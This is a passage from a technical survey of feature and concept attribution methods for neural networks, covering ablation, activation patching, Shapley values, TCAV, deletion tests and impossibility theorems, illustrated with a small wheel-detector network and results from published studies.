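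Computing exact values takes 2^d runs, or more than a million for 20 inputs. Analysts therefore sample random orders, or use Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which is a LIME-style regression with the weights

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

Here k is the number of inputs present and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the d inputs. The weights are infinite when no inputs or all inputs are present, which forces the fit to be exact in those two cases. With 20 inputs, a copy that keeps one input has a weight of 0.05, and one that keeps ten has a weight of about one millionth. But LIME gives low weight to nearly empty copies. When fitted to every combination of inputs, this regression reproduces the Shapley values exactly.

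### Changing activations inside the network

An analyst with access to the network can remove an earlier concept directly by setting its unit to zero, or to its average value, and recomputing the layers above. This is called ablation. Bau and colleagues did this with the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees. In the small network, removing either the spoke detector or the outline detector alone lowers the score from 4 to 2. The two drops add up to the full score because the last layer is linear.

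Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input:

1. Run the network on a source input and store its activations.
2. Run it on the target input, but overwrite one activation with the stored value.
3. Compare the new score with the target's original score.

This takes two ordinary runs plus one for each activation tested. A shortcut called attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate all the effects at once. For the small network, we can use (1, 2, 1) as the source, where the spoke detector outputs 0, the outline detector outputs 3 and the score is 3. Copying in only the spoke value lowers our score from 4 to 2, while copying in only the outline value raises it from 4 to 5. Ablation gave the two detectors equal effects, but compared with this source, only the spoke detector's value raises our input's score.

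The source should differ from the target as little as possible apart from the property of interest. For a language model, the pair might be "The Louvre is in the city of" and "The Prado is in the city of". Both prompts are in English and call for the name of a city, so much of the processing is the same, and a patch mostly affects the identity of the museum. The result holds for prompts of this kind, but the same component may do something unrelated on other prompts.

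### A step along a concept vector

With a CAV, the analyst can add a finite amount of the concept's direction to a layer's activations and run the layers above it, a change that altering a single unit can't produce. This measures the actual change in the output, even if the slope changes along the way, whereas the sensitivity in TCAV is only the slope at the original activations.

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, use such steps to explain errors. Suppose a classifier labels a zebra as an African hunting dog. They search for a combination of concepts that would correct the label if added to the activations a:

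minimise over w: L(correct class, a + Σ_i w_i c_i) + α|w|₁ + β|w|₂

L is small when the upper layers give the correct class a high probability. The other two terms keep the amounts w small and favour using few concepts. Each c_i is a CAV scaled so that one unit is the largest amount of the concept found in the data. A positive amount for stripes would suggest that the network misclassified the zebra because its stripes were faint.

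Abid and colleagues limit the search to keep it from adding absurd amounts of a concept. It can't add a concept that the linear classifier already finds in the image or remove one that is absent, and no step may take a concept beyond the strongest example in the data. The search uses gradient descent to find the amounts, but the explanation is based on what the upper layers output after the change.

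To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained networks on animal photographs in which one class always appeared with the same distractor, such as dogs in snow. The method identified the planted association from a single misclassified image. This is better evidence than a plausible explanation of the zebra example, because the researchers knew what was wrong with the training data. However, the limits on w do not guarantee that any image could produce the altered activations, and a CAV that mixes stripes with grass would add both.

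In a concept-bottleneck model, the intervention is simpler. If the model does not detect a wheel that is present, a person can set the wheel unit to "present" and recompute the output. We can treat the small network's detectors as bottleneck units in the same way. If an expert finds no spokes in the photograph, they can set h1 to 0, which changes the score to 2. This correction takes one run of the later layers. It shows how the output depends on the unit's value, but not why the unit had the wrong value or whether it normally responds to spokes.

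### The effect and its route

All these methods show how a particular change to a particular input affected the score. Occlusion shows that setting x2 to zero raises the wheel score by 1, but not that the change helped the spokes and hurt the outline.

We can measure the effect of each route by setting x2 to zero while holding the other route's detector at its original value. If we hold the outline detector at 2, the spoke detector rises to 2 and the score becomes 6. If we hold the spoke detector at 1 instead, the outline detector falls to 1 and the score becomes 3. Removing x2 therefore raises the score by 2 through the spokes and lowers it by 1 through the outline. CRP separated these same routes with masks. Here, each route needs its own run, and the analyst has to know which units to hold.

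### What stands for absence

The baseline matters as much here as it did for integrated gradients. If the baseline in the small network is grey, (1, 1, 1), instead of zero, occlusion also gives (2, 0, 0).

A fixed colour is only one way to represent a missing input. Lundberg and Lee define the score for a set of known inputs as the average output given those inputs, then approximate it. They first assume that the inputs are independent, which lets them replace the missing inputs with values from other examples, whatever the known inputs are. If they also assume that the model is linear, they can use average values instead.

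These assumptions matter when inputs are correlated. Suppose a detector's score is x1, the data always have x1 = x2, and each averages 1. For the input (2, 2), independent filling gives x1 all the credit for the rise of 1 above the average score, and x2 none. If we instead average only over examples that match the known input, knowing either input determines the other, so each gets half the credit even though the detector never uses x2.

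Covert and colleagues favour filling in removed inputs with values that match the known ones, which they argue is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. Their argument is strong for measuring how informative an input is about the output, but weaker for tracing what a detector uses. If a wheel detector ignored the road, this method would still give the road credit, because a road makes tyres likely. Independent filling avoids this but creates combinations that never occur, such as (2, 1) in the example above.

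### Inputs unlike the training data

A change in the score may come from the damage done to the input rather than from the missing evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval region revealed on a plain background for a balloon. They reduce the problem by starting from a blurred image when they add regions. When they remove regions, they use a constant colour instead, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

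Inpainting replaces the hidden region with plausible content. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes two versions. Zintgraf and colleagues average over likely values given the rest of the image, while FIDO-CA, by Chang and colleagues, fills the region with a generative model. The result looks more like a real photograph, but the generator may restore the evidence that was removed. If the analyst hides only a car's wheel, the most plausible filling is another wheel.

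Resampling from real inputs avoids invented values. Activation patching does this inside the network by copying in activations from another input instead of setting them to zero, a value the unit may never take. Each copied activation is realistic on its own, but its combination with the remaining activations may be unusual. To test attributions, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the regions from the training images and training a new network on them. This brings the altered images into the training distribution, but the test then measures the new network instead of the original.

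Counterfactual images change one concept and leave everything else alone. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's effect on an output f as

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(concept present)] − E[f(image) | do(concept absent)]

The word "do" means the analyst sets the concept instead of comparing images that happen to have it with images that don't. Each pair of images takes two runs.

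Goyal and colleagues tested the idea with pictures of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Yet recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero. The TCAV score for colour was still 1.0, the maximum. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably inflated the score. It may also matter that TCAV counts only the sign of each sensitivity, not its size, so even tiny sensitivities could produce the maximum score.

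Concepts in natural images can't be changed so neatly. Goyal and colleagues train a generative model on images with concept labels, then generate each image twice from the same random code, with and without the concept. They acknowledge that the generator can learn the same correlations as the classifier and, for example, add a car whenever it generates a bicycle. In that case, the measured effect of "bicycle" includes the effect of the car. Some concepts also can't be changed alone, because the presence of one rules out another.

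### Redundant evidence and compensation

Occlusion also gives both tyres zero if either one is enough to bring the wheel detector to its maximum score, say 1. Hiding one tyre leaves the score at 1, as the gradient also suggested, but hiding both lowers it to 0. Shapley values give each tyre 1/2, which is more sensible, but they would be the same for a detector that needed both tyres. To tell the two detectors apart, we have to look at the score for each combination of tyres.

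Activation patching has the same difficulty, and its results depend on the direction of copying. Copying one tyre's activations into a photograph without tyres raises the first detector's score, which shows that one tyre is sufficient. Copying activations from an empty road over either tyre leaves the score unchanged, which shows that neither tyre is necessary. For the detector that needs both tyres, the first test leaves the score unchanged and the second lowers it. An analyst who tries only one direction can therefore miss evidence that the network uses.

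Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. In the language model GPT-2 Small, some attention heads help complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Setting the output of one of these heads to zero makes some heads in later layers contribute more to the answer, so performance falls less than the removed head's original contribution would suggest. One possible cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but networks trained without it seem to have some redundancy too.

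Holding later units at their original values reveals how much they compensate for a removed unit. If a head adds 3 to an output and removing it causes a backup unit to add 2 more, the output falls by 1 when the backup can change and by 3 when the analyst holds it fixed. The drop of 3 measures what the head contributed in the original run, and the drop of 1 measures how much the network depends on it. A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a unit was unimportant.

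### Paying for many runs

The methods above may need thousands of runs for one image. Grouping pixels into regions helps, but the number of combinations still grows quickly. Current work on images often searches for the best regions instead of sampling them at random. A greedy search adds one region at a time, choosing the one that improves the score most. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes about 4,080 runs with 64 regions.

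Greedy search can miss two regions that are useful only together. Gu and colleagues' method, TRACE, therefore samples whole sets of a fixed size, keeps the best ones, and makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round. Starting the greedy search from the resulting set reduced the number of runs for the image classifier ResNet-101 to about 3,730 on correctly classified images. The average score while adding regions in order rose slightly, from 0.841 to 0.848. However, removing regions in the same order lowered the score more slowly than before (an average of 0.142 against 0.130, where lower is better), so the regions that are sufficient for a prediction are not necessarily the ones whose removal does the most damage.

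Gu and colleagues also applied TRACE to vision-language models that had wrongly answered questions about objects in a picture. When shown only the regions TRACE selected, Qwen2.5-VL-3B corrected 255 of 270 answers and LLaVA-v1.5-7B corrected 288 of 300. TRACE selected those regions for their effect on the answer, so the corrections show that the pictures contained enough evidence for a correct answer, but not which regions had misled the model when it saw the whole picture.

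## When do the methods agree, and how can a disagreement be judged?

The main methods give seven different sets of numbers for the small network's wheel score of 4. Methods that need a baseline use zero, except in the last row.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, LRP 0-rule, integrated gradients | 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| LRP γ-rule, γ = 1 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 4 |
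| LRP α1β0-rule | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Shapley values, LIME with equal weights | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient, occlusion | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| RISE | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 9.5 |
| Integrated gradients and occlusion from (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Most rows agree about x3, which affects the score only through the outline detector. That detector responds linearly as long as it stays on. (RISE reports an average score instead of a contribution, and with a grey baseline x3 never changes.)

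The methods disagree about x1 and x2, which both feed into the spoke detector. Removing x1 alone switches the detector off, and occlusion captures this effect but gradient times input does not. Integrated gradients shrinks x1 and x2 together, so the detector stays on. Shapley values average over cases with and without x2, and the α1β0-rule leaves out the path through which x2 lowers the score.

All of these numbers are computed correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces such differences to five choices: the score assigned to a partial input, the reference point, the path from that point, the distribution of perturbations and the rule for passing relevance down. Disagreement is common in practice. The survey cites a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction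 was below 0.5.

### Linear scores

The methods agree when the score is linear. Suppose

s(x) = b + Σ_i w_i x_i

and the baseline is x′. Changing input i from its baseline to its actual value then changes the score by w_i(x_i − x′_i), whatever the other inputs are. Occlusion measures exactly this change. Shapley values average it over all orders, but it is the same in every order. Integrated gradients averages a slope that never varies, and LIME without a penalty on complexity fits the function perfectly. If the baseline is zero, gradient times input and the LRP 0-rule also give w_i x_i, and the bias keeps b.

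Three methods still differ from the rest. The plain gradient gives w_i, which leaves out how much of the input is present. If RISE keeps half the parts on average, it gives b + ½(Σ_j w_j x_j + w_i x_i), so its values differ but it ranks the parts in the same order. The α1β0-rule agrees with the rest only if no term, including the bias, lowers the score.

Many image classifiers compute each class score linearly from the activations of the penultimate layer. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) use this linearity in a proof about concepts in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. They first write the activations as a weighted sum of concept directions v_i, a ≈ Σ_i u_i v_i, where u_i is the amount of concept i in the image. Concept i then contributes u_i(v_i · W) to the class score, where W contains the weights for the class.

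Fel and colleagues then adapt three tests of importance scores. The deletion test removes concepts instead of pixels. The insertion test does the reverse, starting with no concepts and adding them back. The third test removes random sets of concepts and correlates each drop in the model's score with the summed importance of the removed concepts. They prove that in the penultimate layer, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE achieve the best possible result on all three tests.

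The proof relies on the fact that removing a set of concepts lowers the score by the sum of their contributions, so removing the largest contributions first is always optimal. In the third test, the correlation is 1 for any importance score that is a positive multiple of the contribution plus a constant.

The plain gradient is not on the list. For concept i it gives v_i · W, so a concept absent from the image can rank first. TCAV uses the gradient, so in the penultimate layer the sensitivity of a class score to a concept is the same for every image, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

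The theorem covers only the step from concepts to the class score before softmax. It assumes that the concepts reproduce the activations exactly, but in the image classifier ResNet-50, the factorization that Fel and colleagues prefer had a relative reconstruction error of 0.57. Tracing a concept down to pixels involves many nonlinear layers, where there is no reason to expect the methods to agree.

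*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) builds the linear case into a language model, Steerling-8B. A layer just before the output makes every output score an exact sum of concept contributions and a reported remainder. The contributions therefore predict the exact effect of editing a concept in that layer. The concept names can still be wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender, so the contribution reported for "sports" would include both.

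### From a gradient to a replacement

Outside the linear case, a Taylor expansion relates the gradient to the effect of a replacement. If an activation vector changes from h to h′, then

s(h′) − s(h) ≈ ∇s(h) · (h′ − h) + ½ (h′ − h)ᵀ H (h′ − h)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at h. The first term is the gradient's estimate of the change. If h′ is zero, this term is minus the sum of gradient times activation over all units, so gradient times activation is a first-order estimate of ablation. If h′ comes from another input, the first term is the estimate that attribution patching uses.

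If the score is s = h² and h changes from 3 to 1, the score falls from 9 to 1, a change of −8. The slope at 3 is 6 and the step is −2, so the first-order estimate is −12. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4, which corrects the estimate to −8.

The error depends on the starting point. If h changes from 1 to 3 instead, the true change is 8 but the first-order estimate is only 2 × 2 = 4. Running attribution patching in both directions would therefore give −12 and 4 for the same pair of values. Integrated gradients avoids this error when only one activation changes, because it averages the slope between the two values. The average slope between 1 and 3 is 4, which gives the true change of 4 × 2 = 8.

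Second-order terms don't help with ReLUs. For the removal of x1 in the small network, the second derivative is zero, so the second-order term leaves the first-order estimate of −4 uncorrected. No derivative at the starting point contains information about the corner where the spoke detector switches off. (Language models mostly use smooth functions, so second-order corrections have more to work with there.)

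Madsen and colleagues conclude that a gradient predicts the effect of removal well only if the model is nearly linear over the whole change. Ordinary training does nothing to ensure this, and someone who receives a finished model may not be able to tell easily how linear it is. The most direct check is to make a sample of the replacements and compare their measured effects with the gradient estimates.

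### Both needed, or either enough

Methods can agree and still mislead, as in this example with two functions of the same pair of earlier concepts. Both concepts are present, so h = (1, 1), and both functions give a score of 1.

- **Both needed:** s = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1). Removing either concept lowers the score to 0.
- **Either suffices:** s = min(1, h1 + h2). Removing one concept leaves the score at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0.

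| Method | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times activation | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| LRP 0-rule | 1 and 1, with −1 for the bias | 0 and 0, with 1 for the bias |
| Removing one concept | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Removing both concepts | 1 in total | 1 in total |

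When both concepts are needed, the first one added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each concept is second in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5. When either concept suffices, the first one added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each Shapley value is again 0.5. Integrated gradients also gives each concept 0.5 in both cases. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for each concept is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second half when both are needed, and the reverse when either suffices.

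The first three methods all indicate that neither concept matters in the second function, but removing both concepts takes away the whole score. The agreement between the two backward methods is weak evidence, because the 0-rule and gradient times activation are the same calculation in a ReLU network. Removal is a separate experiment, but it also tests only one concept at a time. Shapley values credit both concepts but, as with the two tyres earlier, cannot distinguish the two functions. Integrated gradients cannot distinguish them either.

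Methods may agree because the score is nearly linear or because they share an assumption that does not hold, so their agreement does not prove that an attribution is right.

Removing both concepts together distinguishes the two functions. If this lowers the score by less than the two single removals added together (1 against 2), the score depends on the concepts in combination. If it lowers the score by more (1 against 0), each concept can substitute for the other. The test takes one extra run per pair, which is practical for a few concepts but adds up to 2,016 runs for 64 image regions.

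How a method divides a joint effect can matter to the person reading the explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses the notices in which US lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values, measured against an approved applicant.

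Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 for each of the interacting factors, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the entry for credit use were an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

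Ranking the factors by the effect of removing each one alone would fix this notice but fail in the opposite case, where either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one would change nothing, so neither would appear as a reason.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that two common inferences from attributions can fail badly. The first is that increasing an input with a positive attribution would raise the score, and the second is that an input with an attribution of zero makes no difference. They cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

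The theorems concern methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. Here, linearity means that if the score is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both properties.

Even with only one input, two models can have the same attribution but respond differently to a small change in that input. Let x = 1, with a baseline of 0. The first model computes s = 2x. The second model's score rises by 6 per unit until x = 0.5, then falls by 2 per unit. Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 2 at x = 1, so by completeness both attributions are 2. But a slight increase in x from 1 raises the first score and lowers the second.

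Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both. Suppose someone uses a rule to decide from the attribution which of two behaviours a model has. Let p be the lowest probability that the rule recognises the first behaviour in any model that has it, and q the same for the second. Then

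p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves p + q = 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

This result depends on two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must put some weight outside the range of interest, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models are not, and for them the attributions are correct.

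The theorem limits what someone can conclude from attributions without knowing more about the model. It does not show that attributions for a particular trained network are wrong. In the two-model example, the value of 2 correctly describes the change from the baseline. The mistake is to read it as the effect of small changes near x = 1. Occlusion would also give 2 for both models, so an analyst could make the same mistake with a perturbation method, even though the theorem doesn't cover occlusion.

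Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can perfectly separate models that respond to a sufficiently small change from models that barely respond. The complete methods fail at this task, so the gradient is the better method for this question, even though it has a weaker claim to divide up a score.

They also looked for the problem in trained networks, training ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied single features by up to 10% of their range, recorded the outputs, and checked whether attributions could predict which way the output changed and whether it was unusually responsive to the feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result may be partly due to the task, which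 treated each pixel as a separate feature.

Their remedy is to run the model at many nearby inputs. Suppose the score can change by at most L per unit of input, and the question is whether it changes by ε or more within a distance δ. With n random runs, the probability of detecting such a change is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports a change for a model whose score is constant. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a detection probability of 92%. But the cost rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark covering ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs.

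*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are strongly correlated, because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. If one wheel detector relies more on tyres and another more on hubcaps, a faithful ranking has to change between them, so it isn't stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the order of tyres and hubcaps undecided, which makes it incomplete. A disagreement between two fitted CAVs may therefore reflect a real difference between the detectors rather than a fault in the attribution method.

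### Deletion tests and their circularity

Much of the evidence for particular methods comes from deletion tests, including the comparisons of LRP variants on blurred images and of AttnLRP on text. On the small network, the deletion test gives the same result for every method in the first table, although the methods' values for x2 range from −1 to 2.5. Every method ranks x1 first, and removing x1 lowers the score from 4 to 2. Removing either x2 or x3 next lowers it to 1, and removing the last input lowers it to 0.

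The insertion test is slightly more informative. Adding x1, then x3, then x2 gives scores of 0, 4, 5 and 4. The α1β0-rule gives x2 and x3 equal values, so it could also produce the order x1, x2, x3, with scores of 0, 4, 3 and 4. But both tests depend only on the order of the inputs, so a method that overstates every effect tenfold gets the same result as one that measures each effect exactly.

A test can also favour methods that perform nearly the same operation. Occlusion finds the part whose removal lowers the score most, and removing that part is the best first step in a deletion test with the same baseline. Greedy region search, which TRACE also uses, looks directly for regions that give a good insertion result. In the theorem about the penultimate layer, the tests measure sums of the same contributions that the four winning methods compute.

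Shanklin and colleagues show how exact this overlap can be with a test for credit notices. The test replaces random groups of factors with an approved applicant's values, then correlates each fall in the risk score with the fraction of the notice's reasons that were in the group. If the test weights the groups as Kernel SHAP does, the notice that lists the factors with the largest Shapley values always gets the highest correlation, for any model. A good result would therefore confirm only that the Shapley values were calculated correctly.

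Deletion tests can still be useful. If a method wins a test that uses a different baseline and removes groups of a different size than the method itself did, the result can't follow from the definitions alone.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a less obvious bias in a newer test for language models. The test randomly keeps or blanks out each word, using the word's attribution score as the probability of keeping it. If a method gives every word a high score, the test keeps more of the text, so the model's output changes less.

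On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention, integrated gradients and three other gradient-based methods kept 17 to 21. Random scores did better on the test of whether the kept words are sufficient, scoring 0.132 compared with 0.052 to 0.089 for the other five methods.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency result in both language models they tested. On the opposite test, which removes the important words, random scores still beat several established methods. Without that comparison, those methods' results would have looked like evidence of faithfulness.

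The best method also depended on the test. Grad-ELLM, the researchers' own method, had the highest average on the removal test in both models but not on the sufficiency test. The researchers acknowledge designing it to produce spread-out scores, which suit their corrected tests better than tests based on ranking alone.

### Criteria that prefer different explanations

Sufficiency and removal can also conflict outside these experiments. For example, a wheel detector might add 2 points if it finds at least one tyre and 1 point if it finds a road. A photograph with two tyres and a road then scores 3. One explanation names the left tyre, and another names the road.

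Two tests of the same detector on the same photograph can give different results. If we keep only the named part, the score is 2 for the tyre and 1 for the road, so the tyre is the better explanation. If we remove only the named part, removing the tyre doesn't change the score because the other tyre remains, but removing the road lowers it by 1, so the road is the better explanation.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three common criteria. They then rewrite eight criteria in a shared form, which shows that each tests one of three claims:

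| Claim | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers predict changes in the score | Change various inputs and compare the predicted with the observed changes | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| The score depends on the named parts | Remove or disturb those parts and look for a large change | Comprehensiveness, deletion curves |
| The named parts support the score by themselves | Keep those parts, or disturb only the rest, and look for a small change | Sufficiency, insertion curves |

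They conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation should describe the model accurately, but a list of important features doesn't define "important". The analyst has to choose a definition, and the purpose of the explanation can justify that choice. The purpose of the credit notices supports comparing the applicant with someone who narrowly qualified, but it doesn't determine how to divide joint effects among the features.

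This argument explains the conflicts well, but an analyst could also use it to justify choosing a criterion after seeing which one gives the best result. The analyst can avoid this by stating the claim before running the test. For example, they would remove the road to test the claim that the detector relies on it, or hide everything except one tyre to test the claim that one tyre is enough.

### Networks with known rules

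Researchers can also judge a disagreement by building a network whose rule is known in advance. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects one pattern of atoms in a molecule. The networks made no classification errors in tests on millions of molecules, so when an attribution method highlights the wrong atoms, the cause can't be a shortcut the network learned.

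They gave each network two alternative final steps. One takes the strongest match anywhere in the molecule, and the other computes a kind of "or" that levels off at 1. With the second step, the gradient and gradient times input failed because the output was flat, as in the "either suffices" case. Integrated gradients ranked every atom in the pattern above every atom outside it for 11 of the 14 networks.

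In one molecule, integrated gradients wrongly gave a carbon atom outside the pattern more credit than a nitrogen group inside it. Raising the carbon's features from zero to their actual values, with the rest of the molecule unchanged, had no effect on the prediction. But integrated gradients scales up all the atoms' features together. Near the end of the path, when every feature was at about 98% of its value, the detector was close to its threshold and the carbon briefly increased the output. The carbon's credit came from these partly scaled inputs, which the network would never receive because they don't correspond to any real molecule.

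Matuszek and colleagues then built a second network for one of the patterns. This network made the same predictions on real molecules but passed redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. Integrated gradients had ranked the atoms perfectly in the first network, but in the second it also assigned credit to atoms outside the pattern.

These experiments show that the failures can happen and how, but not how often they occur in trained networks. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank methods. Its correct answers also depend on a choice about what counts as important. If a molecule contains the pattern twice, the benchmark counts the atoms of both copies as important, although removing one copy would not change the prediction. A method that accurately reported the effects of single removals would therefore be marked wrong.

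### What to check next

A disagreement is useful because its form often indicates which experiment to run next.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is near zero, but removal changes the score | The score has levelled off | Average the gradient along a path, or try replacements of several sizes |
| Gradient times input differs greatly from single removal | The slope changes on the way to the baseline | Run the network at several values in between |
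| Single removals have little effect, but Shapley values are large | Several parts carry the same evidence | Remove those parts together |
| Single removals add up to much more than a joint removal | The parts work only in combination | Run each combination of the parts |
| An input is negative under the 0-rule and positive under the α1β0-rule | The input supports the score by one route and opposes it by another | Trace or hold each route separately |
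| The result changes with the baseline | The baselines pose different questions | Choose the baseline that matches the question, and report the others |
| Removal has a large effect, but realistic replacement does not | The network reacts to the damage, or the replacement restores the evidence | Inspect the replacements and try ones that clearly lack the evidence |
| Keeping and removing the named parts favour different explanations | The tests examine different claims | State the claim, then use the test that fits it |
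| Two fits of the same detector give different sources | The training examples contain correlated evidence | Test both detectors on examples where the evidence comes apart |

For x1 in the small network, the difference between gradient times input and occlusion fits the second pattern in the table. Lowering x1 from 2 to 0 in steps of 0.5 gives wheel scores of 4, 3, 2, 2 and 2, so the slope is 2 only until x1 reaches 1.

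## Do concept detectors rely on the evidence their names suggest?

If the heatmap for a wheel detector is brightest on the road, either the attribution method has highlighted the wrong region or the detector responds to roads. Because the map looks the same in both cases, comparing it with the wheel's known position reveals the mismatch but not its cause.

### Shapes with known positions

Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, compared occlusion with two gradient-based methods for locating CAV concepts. They generated 7,500 pictures, each showing a large shape on a black background, with smaller shapes such as stars and hexagons inside the large one. The layout imitates skin lesions and the small features that indicate a diagnosis. The ten kinds of small shape are the concepts, and certain combinations determine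 the picture's class. Lucieri and colleagues trained three networks to predict the class and used another 6,000 pictures to fit a linear classifier for each concept.

For occlusion, they moved a 30-pixel black square across the picture in steps of 10 pixels and recorded the concept score. They kept the brightest 2% of each map and compared it with a circle drawn around the shape. Averaged over the ten concepts, the occlusion maps covered 68% of the circle (their recall), compared with 38% and 36% for the gradient methods. Occlusion also had the highest overlap score (the shared area divided by the combined area), at 26%. That score is low partly because 2% of the map is too large an area for very small shapes.

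These results don't show whether backward methods work better than perturbation methods, because the gradient methods did not differentiate the concept score. Lucieri and colleagues used the CAV only to select activations, keeping roughly the 10% with the largest weights. They then took the gradients of those activations for 15 noisy copies of the picture. One variant averages the squared gradients, and the other, VarGrad, computes the variance of the gradients.

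In the small network, the CAV is (2, 1), so the selection would keep only the spoke detector, whose gradient is (1, −1, 0). Squaring gives (1, 1, 0), whereas the gradient of the wheel score is (2, −1, 1). The squared result omits x3 and makes x2 appear to support the wheel as much as x1, although x2 lowers the score. VarGrad also gives zero wherever the gradient is constant, even if the gradient is large. Lucieri and colleagues did not test LRP or integrated gradients.

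The averages include pictures that the concept classifier got wrong, so classifier errors may explain some of the misses. Localization was best in the most complex network, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether that network's concept classifiers were the most or least accurate.

Lucieri and colleagues also trained a network to classify photographs of faces as male or female. The positions of the concepts were not marked in these photographs, so the researchers judged the maps by eye. The maps for "lipstick" mostly highlighted the lips, although the gradient maps often included the cheeks. The maps for "sideburns" highlighted beards in general, never sideburns specifically, and the maps for "goatee" and "mustache" rarely differed from each other. The "bald" detector often responded to hats.

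Lucieri and colleagues suggest that the network learned a general representation of facial hair because its task did not require telling styles apart. Occlusion maps support this interpretation better than gradient maps would, since a bright beard on an occlusion map means that covering the beard lowered the score. However, the beard is covered with a black patch, which is a poor approximation of a shaven chin.

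### Maps that cover the whole bird

Concept detectors that rely on the wrong evidence are a particular problem in concept-bottleneck models, because users are supposed to inspect and correct the concept scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes three ways to train such a model, whose first part computes the concept scores and whose second part computes the output from them. In independent training, the second part learns to predict the output from the true concept labels, and in sequential training it learns to do so from the first part's scores. Joint training fits both parts at once.

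Much of the research uses CUB, the labelled photographs of 200 bird species on which Bai and colleagues tested Concept Gradient. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) traced concept scores to pixels with the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three methods highlighted the leg for "leg color". They concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image, but they also thought that existing saliency methods might be unsuited to these models.

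In another experiment, which didn't depend on heatmaps, they trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using one concept at a time. For one concept, a predictor given its true value had an error of 0.80. The error was 0.79 for the independently trained model but only 0.44 for the jointly trained one. The joint model's concept score must therefore have contained information about the arthritis grade that the concept itself doesn't provide. This problem comes from joint training, so it doesn't explain the independent model's misplaced heatmaps.

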